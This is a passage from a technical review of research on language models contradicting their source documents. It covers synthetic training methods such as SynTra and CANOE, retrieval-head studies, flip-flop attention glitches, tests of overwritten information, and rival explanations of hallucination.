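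Familiar words in an arbitrary arrangement would make a better control than invented names. For example, the text could say that a particular office moved its budget meeting to Thursday. A model could not have memorised that fact, and the word "Thursday" is common in training data. If the model still answers that the meeting is on Wednesday, neither a remembered fact nor an unfamiliar name is a plausible cause.

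## Training on a synthetic task and testing on real documents

If the same fault causes a model's errors on a synthetic task and on real documents, correcting it by training on the synthetic task should also make the model more faithful to real documents. Most researchers who have tried this wanted to improve models rather than explain their errors, but their results provide some evidence about causes.

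### SynTra and the names retrieval task

*Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SynTra method, short for "synthetic transfer". In its synthetic task, a model is given a list of 100 random names and asked for the first five, in order, whose first name starts with a certain letter. The model hallucinates if it gives a name that isn't on the list. Under the strict definition, this is a contradiction, because the list is complete.

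The experiments used two models with 13 billion parameters, Orca and Vicuna. Before training, both gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers contained only names from the list.

SynTra has four steps:

1. A program generates lists of names and questions about them, each with exactly one correct answer.
2. The researchers add ten vectors to the end of the system message, the standing instruction that comes before every prompt. The model processes these vectors like tokens, but they don't have to correspond to any words.
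3. Training adjusts the 51,200 numbers in these vectors to make the correct answers more likely. The model's own parameters stay the same.
4. The researchers keep the trained vectors in the system message and give the model real documents.

Jones and colleagues expected the learned addition to work like a general instruction, which might carry over to other tasks better than changes to the whole model would.

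Training on names alone can also teach a model irrelevant habits. The correct answers never contain line breaks, for example, so a model may learn to avoid them, even though a clinical report with four headings needs them. SynTra therefore includes reference data, which are ordinary questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset. On these, training tries to keep the model's output the same as before. The combined loss, which training minimizes, is

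$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{names}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ref}}.$$

The first term is small when the model gives the correct list of names a high probability, and the second is small when its probabilities on the reference questions are close to the original model's. Jones and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and used 50,000 examples of each kind. The reference data partly worked as intended. Training on names alone reduced Vicuna's rate of line breaks in clinical reports from 83.1% to 28.5%, but with the reference data the rate fell only to 57.0%.

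### Results on search answers, meetings and clinical reports

Jones and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 web search questions with retrieved passages, 852 questions about meeting transcripts, and 207 conversations between doctors and patients, which the models had to turn into clinical reports. GPT-4 judged whether each response contained anything the source did not support. These are the hallucination rates, with reference data included in all training:

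| Model | Trained part | Search answers | Meeting summaries | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% | 25.8% |
| Orca | Addition to system message | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% | 18.3% |
| Orca | Whole model | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna | None | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna | Addition to system message | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% | 33.4% |
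| Vicuna | Whole model | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

The learned addition lowered both averages, but about four fifths of Orca's improvement came from the clinical reports. Of the six changes it produced, only Orca's change on the clinical reports is clearly larger than the sampling error. Vicuna's meeting summaries got slightly worse, though this may be chance.

Retraining all of Orca's weights raised its average to about 31%, with or without reference data, even though full retraining worked better than the learned addition on the names task itself. If the two kinds of error had the same cause, full retraining should also have helped more on real documents. Jones and colleagues suggest that it picked up more incidental features of the names task, such as the missing line breaks.

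A model can also lower its hallucination rate by writing less. To check for this, Jones and colleagues used medical software to count entities, such as diagnoses and medicines, in the clinical reports. An entity counted as supported if it also appeared in the conversation. With the learned addition, Orca's reports had 19.2% fewer unsupported entities and only 1.4% fewer supported ones, so it was not simply leaving out details. Vicuna's had 32.3% fewer unsupported entities and 14.8% fewer supported ones, so part of its improvement probably came from writing less.

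This check misses many contradictions. If a patient stopped taking ibuprofen and the report states that the patient takes it, "ibuprofen" still counts as supported. GPT-4's judgments don't separate contradictions from other unsupported details either. Jones and colleagues first asked GPT-4 whether the source supported the response, contradicted it or didn't contain enough information to tell. This gave hallucination rates below 3%, which they considered far too low, so they asked GPT-4 to look for unsupported details instead. SynTra's results therefore show fewer unsupported claims overall, but not necessarily fewer contradictions.

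### CANOE: synthetic questions and reinforcement learning

A later method, CANOE, uses more varied questions. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, collected about 30,000 facts from the database Wikidata and had GPT-4o write passages and questions based on them. The database supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data. The 10,000 training questions are of four types, shown here with illustrative examples:

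| Type | What the passage contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Super Mario originated in Japan. | Japan |
| Requires reasoning | Nintendo created Super Mario. Nintendo is based in Japan. | Japan |
| Inconsistent | The first passage, mixed with passages about other subjects | Japan |
| Counterfactual | Super Mario originated in Brazil. | Brazil |

CANOE trains the model by reinforcement learning, using a variant of a method called GRPO. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each response has to include some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. It can earn three rewards:

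- The short answer matches the correct one exactly.
- The model can still find the correct short answer when it receives the long answer in place of the passage.
- The response follows the required format.

The second reward matters because models trained only on short answers started copying fragments of the passage, even when a task called for full sentences. Llama-3-8B's longer responses scored 23.5 for quality with ordinary GRPO, compared with 79.7 with CANOE and 64.3 for the original model.

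Si and colleagues tested the models on 11 datasets. For the three that require longer responses, the table gives the share of responses in which an automatic checker found every statement supported:

| Model | News summaries | Simplified text | Long answers | Average score, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.2% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised training | 62.2% | 74.2% | 55.3% | 56.4 |
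| Llama-3-8B, CANOE | 74.4% | 84.4% | 64.9% | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 82.3% | 63.4% | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CANOE | 75.7% | 91.1% | 68.4% | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 88.1% | 70.3% | 65.3 |

CANOE improved both models on all three longer tasks, none of which appeared in its training data. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct answers, made Llama slightly worse on all three when it used the same 10,000 questions. The improvement therefore depended heavily on the training method, not only on the synthetic data.

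CANOE's Llama model has a higher average score than GPT-4o, mainly because three of the datasets use deliberately false passages. On one of the three, it scored 80.9% and GPT-4o scored 42.7%. All three closely resemble the counterfactual questions in CANOE's training data. GPT-4o did better on all three longer tasks.

Si and colleagues also replaced individual question types with easier or factual questions. Llama's average on the longer tasks fell from 74.6 to 69.7 without counterfactual passages, to 70.2 without inconsistent ones and to 71.7 without reasoning questions. Before training, the model scored 66.6. So learning to set aside remembered facts probably accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement.

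### Fictional worlds and altered documents

GPT-4o wrote CANOE's passages, but a simple program can also generate such passages. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate short encyclopedia articles about fictional people, along with questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" The model received all 25 articles about one fictional world and had to combine facts from several of them.

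They used GRPO to train four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 such questions, then tested them on five collections of more realistic questions with passages. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its score by 56% to 131%, depending on the collection. As with CANOE, supervised training on synthetic examples did not carry over to the realistic questions. Reinforcement learning on real questions like those in the test still worked better than training on fictional ones. The scores measure correct answers rather than hallucinations, so some of the improvement may come from questions the models previously got wrong without contradicting the passage.

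Another approach starts from real documents and changes their details. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) had a language model rename the entities and alter the numbers in 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, technical standards and company filings. In one check, a model that wasn't shown the document answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly, but scored close to zero after the standard was rewritten.

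To make sure each question required the document, the team had a large model answer it with and without the text. They kept the question only if the answer with the text met at least 60% of the grading criteria, the answer without it met at most 30%, and the two differed by at least 40 percentage points. Nearly a third of the questions failed at first. In a comparison using 3,000 training examples, this filter raised the final score from 17.75% to 19.17%.

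Training on the full set of 9,625 examples had a much larger effect, raising Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 13.7% to 22.8% on CL-bench, a set of long-document tasks in which an answer must meet every criterion to pass. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 24.6%, slightly above the 23.9% of Qwen3.8-2.4T, a far larger model. But Qwen3.8-2.4T had also written the answers and reasoning used to train the smaller model, so the gain reflects both practice with documents and imitation of a stronger model. With other models as teachers, supervised training reached only 19.7% or 19.8%.

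The AllSpark Team also tried contexts written entirely by language models and found that they helped little, because they were simple and too similar. Kabra and colleagues, however, got useful transfer from articles generated from templates. The two groups used different models, training methods and tests, so it isn't clear how realistic synthetic documents need to be.

### Whether synthetic training strengthens the same lookup

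The most direct evidence of a shared mechanism comes from the attention heads that copy information from the context. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, trained Llama-3-8B on real and synthetic versions of the same tasks and compared the retrieval heads that each version produced. For questions that required three facts from a text of 32,000 tokens, they found:

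| Training data | Retrieval heads | Score on real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | 0.45 |
| Synthetic text with real names | 112 | 0.41 |
| Lists of symbols | 74 | 0.32 |
| None | Not reported | 0.22 |

Most of the attention heads from synthetic training also appeared in the set from real training. The model generally did better on real questions when the two sets matched more closely.

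Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads mattered in another task, which was to find the one relevant document among many. A model trained on lists of symbols scored 0.48, barely above the 0.45 of an untrained model. Replacing the activations of its shared heads with those from a model trained on real documents raised its score to 0.73, while doing the same with random heads raised it only to 0.50. Synthetic training had therefore involved some of the right heads without making them work well on real text.

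In *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) had earlier found clearer transfer from a similar task, in which a model looks up numbers in a list of dictionaries. After training on only 150 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 10.5% on questions whose answer was in the tenth of 20 documents. Their texts had about 4,000 tokens, an eighth of the length Zhao and colleagues used, so lookup practice may help less in longer texts.

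These studies make a shared lookup mechanism plausible. But they measure whether the model finds the right answer, and neither shows that faulty lookup caused the unsupported claims that SynTra and CANOE reduced.

### Other ways training could help

Training might instead make a model more likely to answer from the passage when it conflicts with the model's memory. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested this with small open models and passages that contradicted known facts. They used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before training, among Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers that matched either the passage or the remembered fact, 58.6% matched the passage. Training raised this to 96.4% on passages like those it had trained on, so the model contradicted such passages with remembered facts less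 often.

Before training, the researchers had measured the average difference in the model's activations between cases where it followed the passage and cases where it followed memory. On another dataset, adding this difference to the model's activations without the training produced 35% of the improvement that training did. Subtracting it from the trained model's activations removed most of the improvement. The model also relied on nearly the same attention heads before and after training. It apparently already had a way to favour the passage, and training made it do so more often.

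Training can therefore reduce contradictions by shifting a preference, without repairing a failing lookup. Gupta and Gupta don't extend this conclusion to CANOE, which used different data and rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides related evidence from a more general reward. Training a model on unrelated data with a reward for answers that the context supported made it more faithful to deliberately false passages than rewarding correct answers alone.

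Caution is another possibility, because a model that declines to answer can't contradict anything. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* by pairing each question with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contained the information needed to answer. A faithful model should answer when given that passage and say it doesn't know when given the other. Of the 39 models they tested, 35 were clearly more likely to answer without enough information than to decline when they had it.

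They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of questions:

| Training | Several facts: answered without evidence | Several facts: declined despite evidence | One fact: answered without evidence | One fact: declined despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 7% | 45% | 6% |
| Evidence only for several-fact questions | 63% | 3% | 1% | 62% |
| Evidence only for one-fact questions | 3% | 96% | 83% | 1% |
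| Both passages for each question | 18% | 11% | 14% | 8% |

In the second row, unsupported answers to one-fact questions fell from 45% to 1% because the model had mostly learned to decline that type of question, whatever the passage contained. A test that counted only unsupported answers would make this look like a great success. When the model trained on both passages for each question, it gave far fewer unsupported answers and still usually answered when the passage supported an answer.

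SynTra's entity counts are a rough check for caution, and Orca did better on it than Vicuna. Caution doesn't explain CANOE's results well, because all of its training questions had answers. In one of Si and colleagues' examples, Qwen replied before training that the passages didn't mention what Greeks say when they break plates. After training, it found a character in a television episode who shouts "Opa!" while breaking plates and suggested this as the answer.

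Synthetic training may also improve reasoning in general. Kabra and colleagues found that training on arithmetic word problems, or on puzzles about who is lying, improved answers to questions about real passages. The AllSpark Team's supervised training raised their model's score from 47.4% to 63.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles that don't involve documents. A model that works through problems more carefully would probably make fewer mistakes with documents too, even if its earlier mistakes had many causes.

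Jones and colleagues think that the errors on the names task and on real documents probably share a mechanism, but they write that they "do not know what properties causally reduce hallucination". Before settling on the names task, they asked models to reverse the words in a sentence and to combine two sentences by alternating their words. The models did badly on both, but their errors didn't resemble hallucinations. When asked to alternate words, for example, they often put one sentence after the other. Jones and colleagues tried no other synthetic tasks and reported no transfer results for these two, so it is unclear whether SynTra worked because the names task involves retrieval or because almost any practice at following exact instructions would have helped.

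## Whether synthetic failures explain errors in deployed models

Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that attention glitches also occur in large language models and cause some of their closed-domain hallucinations, but they did not test this. Later experiments show that deployed models make errors like those on flip-flop strings, though similar errors can have different causes.

### What the hypothesis claims

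The most detailed version of the hypothesis, in the paper's appendix, is that large language models process formal languages, such as arithmetic or code, with internal subnetworks that work like flip-flops or more general versions of them. If such subnetworks exist, gaps in the training data will sometimes make them retrieve the wrong item, and some of these errors will reach the output.

This version is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. For example, a summary that attaches a date to the wrong event contradicts its source, but the model that wrote it was not processing a formal language. The size of the claimed effect is also vague. The abstract attributes "some of" the closed-domain hallucinations to attention glitches, which would be true if there were a single confirmed case. The conclusion attributes a "non-negligible portion" of reasoning errors to these glitches.

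Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three parts of their definition of an attention glitch are open to interpretation, including what counts as retrieval. In the flip-flop task, the network retrieves the bit that was written last. They also allow it to retrieve anything it can represent, chosen by a different rule, such as "the earliest". If retrieval is defined too broadly, it includes almost every use of the context, and every contradiction becomes an attention glitch by definition. If it covers only overwritten values, it excludes cases where a model misreads a document with no revisions.

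It is also unclear what counts as perfect retrieval outside formal languages. A flip-flop string has one correct answer at each read, but a document has many acceptable summaries. A researcher would have to decide which details a summary must preserve before calling any retrieval imperfect.

The third open choice is which part of the network has to fail: a single attention head, a group of heads, a few layers or the whole network. This matters because trained flip-flop networks often answered correctly even when individual heads attended to the wrong symbols, so a single-head standard would count glitches that did not cause wrong answers.

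### The 2023 tests on pretrained models

Liu and colleagues turned flip-flop strings into short stories about a light switch. A write instruction became "Alice turns the light on" or "Alice turns the light off", and an ignore instruction became "Bob eats a banana" or "Bob eats an apple". After a short example, the model had to complete the sentence "The light is turned". They tested five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX-20B, on 500 stories of each length. The larger models generally did best, but all of them got worse as the stories grew longer.

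This shows that models trained on ordinary text can follow overwritten information in a story but don't do so reliably. It gives little evidence about why they fail. Bob's sentences never mention the light, so they are weaker distractors than the ignored bits in a flip-flop string. The models also had to work out the task from the example, and Liu and colleagues warn that this can cause unrelated errors.

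Their addition problems are weaker evidence, because they chose them to make the models fail. One of GPT-4's wrong answers is what an adder would give if it lost the carry twice. Three of the other wrong answers don't fit that explanation:

| Model | Problem | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84935834 + 23572898 | 108508732 | 108008732 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80087394 + 63457948 | 143545342 | 143045342 |
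| GPT-4 | 5101611078665398 + 8969499832688802 | 14071110911354200 | 14071110911354196 |

In both of GPT-3.5's answers, a 5 became a 0, whereas a lost carry would have made it a 4. GPT-4 got the last digit wrong, which no carry can affect. The models may have looked up the wrong digits in some other way, but we can't tell this from the answers alone. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the models' arithmetic was not robust, and add that a different prompt might have produced reliable answers.

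The GPT-4 test on flip-flop strings was a single conversation in ChatGPT. The researchers explained the rules, and GPT-4 restated them correctly. It then answered correctly on strings of up to 400 symbols. Given 1,000 symbols, it interpreted `w` as "white" and `i` as "ink", and described a machine that turns ink on and off over a sheet of paper. This interpretation contradicts the rules it was given, but it is a different failure from retrieving an outdated bit.

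In the 2023 paper, size had no consistent effect among the small networks trained on flip-flop strings, but larger pretrained models did better on the light-switch stories. The paper's evidence about GPT-4 consists of one conversation and a few hand-picked sums. Opper and colleagues later overstated these results when they cited the paper as finding that the problem is "scale-invariant" and persists "even up to GPT-4".

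### Later tests of overwritten information

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, ran a much larger test of the same ability. Each model read a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat", and then had to give the latest value in each category. In the tests with 46 categories, the number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400.

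Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates did about as much damage as going from 100 to 200. The wrong answers also changed:

- With few updates, they were usually values that the latest one had only recently replaced.
- With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream.
- With the most updates, many were values that had never appeared, though some still came from the first few updates.

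An answer that gives a value the text later replaces is an intrinsic hallucination. Telling the language models to disregard older values barely helped. The pattern resembles errors on dense flip-flop strings. Some flip-flop networks also attended to a write near the start of the string.

Another of Wang and Sun's experiments is harder to explain by faults in individual lookups. The stream always had 46 categories, with a fixed number of updates in each, but they varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked about two categories but less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46. If older values interfered with each lookup separately, its accuracy per category should have stayed about the same. Wang and Sun suggest that the lookups share a limited capacity. The answers the model has already written might also interfere with the next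 one.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes these errors to standard attention, which includes every stored entry in each calculation and can't selectively suppress old ones. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and Sun's results come from the models' answers, which don't show what attention retrieved. Across 30 open models, larger ones handled competing values better, while the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference.

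Writing out their reasoning helps models on some tests of this kind. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models follow a series of changes to a described situation. GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 8B did much worse once the tracking depth reached two. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B kept acceptable accuracy at greater depths, particularly when they wrote out their reasoning. A model could still fail at a lookup that it did within a single reasoning step without writing it out.

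By late 2026 the best models handled simple overwriting well. Their remaining errors in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* occurred on long inputs where a new value depended on an old one, as in "The meeting will now be two days later than planned". Flip-flops alone can't track repeated shifts like this, so a flip-flop fault is a less likely explanation for those errors.

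Smaller models were less reliable. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 reached only about 90% accuracy on repeated reassignments, even in their best of six text formats. When variables never changed, even smaller models were nearly perfect if the text called them "magic numbers", but close to chance if it described the same assignments as entries in spreadsheet cells. The assignments were in the same order, so the wording must have affected whether the models treated the text as the same task.

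### What it would take to show a cause

To show that faulty lookups cause contradictions in a deployed model, researchers would need evidence for each step between the fault and the output:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The model contains a component that looks up items in the context | Good for copying from a passage, much weaker for finding the latest of several values |
| The model uses this component on the document | Switching off retrieval heads reduced accuracy on real passages in some models but made no special difference in another |
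| When the model contradicts the document, the component has returned the wrong item | Wu and colleagues saw active retrieval heads attend to the wrong place when models copied irrelevant text |
| Correcting what the component returns corrects the output | Chen and colleagues corrected about a third of wrong token choices by strengthening the contribution of the evidence |
| Such faults cause a measured share of all contradictions | None |

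These results come from different models, tasks and components, so together they don't fully explain any one error. The intervention by Chen and colleagues strengthened everything that attention carried from the evidence, so it might correct an answer even if the original lookup had worked and knowledge from training had overridden the result.

Some researchers look for signs of hallucination in attention weights. *LEMON* (2026) describes one such method, Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each token the model writes, the method compares the average attention to the prompt with the average attention to the response so far. A token is more likely to be hallucinated when the model attends mainly to its own response.

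This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way if a model attends less to a document once knowledge from training has determined the model's answer. The measure would also miss some attention glitches. A head that puts all its weight on an outdated value in the document is still attending to the prompt, so its Lookback score would look normal.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each head's attention differs from an even spread over the tokens. No head with the same layer and number helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers in all three model families tested. This is unsurprising, because nothing makes heads with the same number serve the same function in separately trained models.

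The missing measurement would start with contradictions that human readers had confirmed. Suppose a researcher collected 200 of these, traced the lookup in each, and replaced the wrong item with the right one. If this corrected 50 outputs, and an unrelated change of the same size corrected 10, faulty lookups would account for roughly 40 of the 200 errors, or 20%. The researcher would also have to check that the same intervention did not change correct answers, because it might simply push the model towards any detail in the document.

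### Guessing, missing information and mistaken judges

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination differently. They argue that pretraining produces some errors for statistical reasons, and that later training and evaluation reward models for guessing when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

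This could turn a doubtful lookup into a confident contradiction. Suppose a model reads the budget memo and assigns a probability of 60% to "Thursday" and 40% to "Wednesday". On an ordinary test, an answer of "Thursday" has an expected score of 0.6, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer cost nine points, the expected score for answering would be

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3,$$

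so the model should decline. The scoring rule explains why the model answers at all, but not why it is unsure when the memo plainly gives the day. Flip-flop networks also retrieved wrong bits without any training that rewarded guessing over admitting uncertainty, so that kind of reward isn't necessary for a lookup to fail.

Kalai and colleagues' main example of an intrinsic hallucination has another cause. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has one D. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar errors, with answers as high as 7. The models probably struggle because they receive the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counted correctly by spelling the word out first.

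A model could retrieve all four pieces of "DEEPSEEK" correctly and still miscount, so this contradiction doesn't require an attention glitch. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscount as a "poor model" error, which means either that no model of the given type could do the task well or that one could but training did not find it.

They illustrate the first case with an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next.

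Their theory gives a general lower bound for questions with $C$ possible answers, only one of them correct:

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G}),$$

where $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type could achieve at telling valid answers from invalid ones. In the flip-flop task there are two possible bits, so the bound is simply $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$. For strings of a fixed length, a hand-built Transformer solves the task, which makes this value zero. The bound therefore doesn't explain the errors of trained Transformers. They belong to the second case, in which a good solution exists but training produces a worse one.

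Kalai and colleagues also list unfamiliar inputs as a source of error, which is consistent with the errors models make on rare flip-flop strings. Their statistical account applies to any architecture, but they accept that particular architectures can introduce further errors. Attention glitches would be one such error, so the two explanations are compatible.

Some reported contradictions may not be model errors. If a memo says "Wednesday's meeting has been moved forward a day", some readers will think the meeting is now on Tuesday and others on Thursday. A judge who expects one answer will mark the other as a contradiction, even if the model retrieved every word correctly. Automatic judges also make mistakes. Any estimate of how many errors come from faulty lookups has to exclude such cases.

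### Why false claims about the world need a separate explanation

A flip-flop network always has the answer in its context, so its errors are weak evidence of what a model does when the answer is missing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates. The prompt did not contain the date, so even perfect attention to the prompt could not have helped.

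The remedies differ as well. A model can avoid inventing a birthday by learning the date, looking it up or admitting that it doesn't know. None of these would fix a network that reads "Thursday" in a memo and answers "Wednesday". Liu and colleagues make no claim about open-domain hallucinations and say that these may be unrelated to attention glitches.

When a model searches for a fact and receives a document that contains it, the model no longer has to remember the answer, but it still has to read the document correctly. A search result that lists a former and a current director, for example, presents much the same problem as two writes to one variable. Better search can therefore reduce invented facts without reducing contradictions of the retrieved text.

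### Predictions and the tests so far

If flip-flop faults cause many contradictions, a language model whose architecture handles flip-flops reliably should contradict documents less often than an equally capable standard Transformer. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this. It compared Transformers with recurrent and hybrid models on 20 tasks measuring either faithfulness to a context or knowledge of facts, and found that neither group hallucinated more overall.

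Individual tasks showed large differences. MemoTrap asks a model to complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, so it tests whether the model follows the prompt or repeats what it has memorized. PopQA asks for obscure facts without providing a source. Higher scores are better on both:

| Recurrent or hybrid model | Standard Transformer | MemoTrap scores | PopQA scores |
|---|---|---|---|
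| FalconMamba | Falcon | 58.8 and 38.9 | 0.7 and 17.5 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | Gemma 2 2B | 53.7 and 42.7 | 7.6 and 13.6 |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 43.4 and 34.4 | 16.0 and 18.2 |

In each pair of scores, the recurrent or hybrid model is listed first. These models followed the prompt better but knew fewer obscure facts, which again suggests that the two kinds of hallucination have different causes. Huang and colleagues also found that smaller recurrent and hybrid models were often more faithful than Transformers, but improved less when they were made larger or trained to follow instructions.

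The MemoTrap result only partly supports the prediction. MemoTrap's prompts are short and contain no series of overwritten values, so failures probably occur because a memorized phrase overrides the instruction. The models in each pair also differ in training. Mamba and Pythia, which were trained on the same data, did not show the same contrast. Huang and colleagues think these models had too little training for it to appear.

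The 2026 state-tracking benchmark provides a closer comparison for overwriting. Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers trained directly on the task were almost as reliable on very long inputs as purely recurrent networks. But neither of the two Olmo 3 models pretrained on ordinary text, a Transformer and a hybrid, was reliable. An architecture that can learn to overwrite reliably from a synthetic task doesn't necessarily learn to do so from ordinary text.

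Another problem with using recurrent models as a test is that their fixed-size memory may make them contradict long documents more often, even if they handle revisions perfectly. Threshold Relative Attention would allow a fairer test because it solved the flip-flop task without such a memory, but Opper and colleagues did not measure how faithfully their language model answered questions about documents. The missing experiment is to train two models that are identical except that one uses standard attention and the other uses Threshold Relative Attention, then compare how often they contradict the same documents.

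The hypothesis also predicts that a document that revises the same detail several times will cause more contradictions than one of equal length that states it once, and that most of the wrong answers will be earlier values. Wang and Sun found a similar pattern for lists of updates. A test on contracts with amendments, or on long email threads, would show whether the pattern holds for documents people use.

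Training a model on overwriting tasks offers a more specific test. If the training repairs the relevant component, it should reduce errors about revised details much more than errors about details that appear only once. If both kinds of error fall equally, the training has probably made the model more faithful to the text in general. SynTra's synthetic training reduced unsupported claims, but its results don't show which of these happened.

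### What synthetic tasks can establish

Even without answering these questions, synthetic tasks can show that a failure is possible and rule out some explanations. The flip-flop errors show that intrinsic hallucination can occur without missing information, incorrect training labels or conflicting knowledge about the world.

The same errors are a reason to be cautious about good test scores. A model that never confuses dates in a company's test set of typical documents could still confuse them in an unusually long series of amendments.

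A synthetic task gives stronger evidence about deployed models when researchers design it around an error they have already measured in real text, as Arora and colleagues did with their recall task. Researchers studying intrinsic hallucination could do the same by collecting contradictions from deployed models, sorting them by the kind of lookup each required, and then building a synthetic task for the most common kind.
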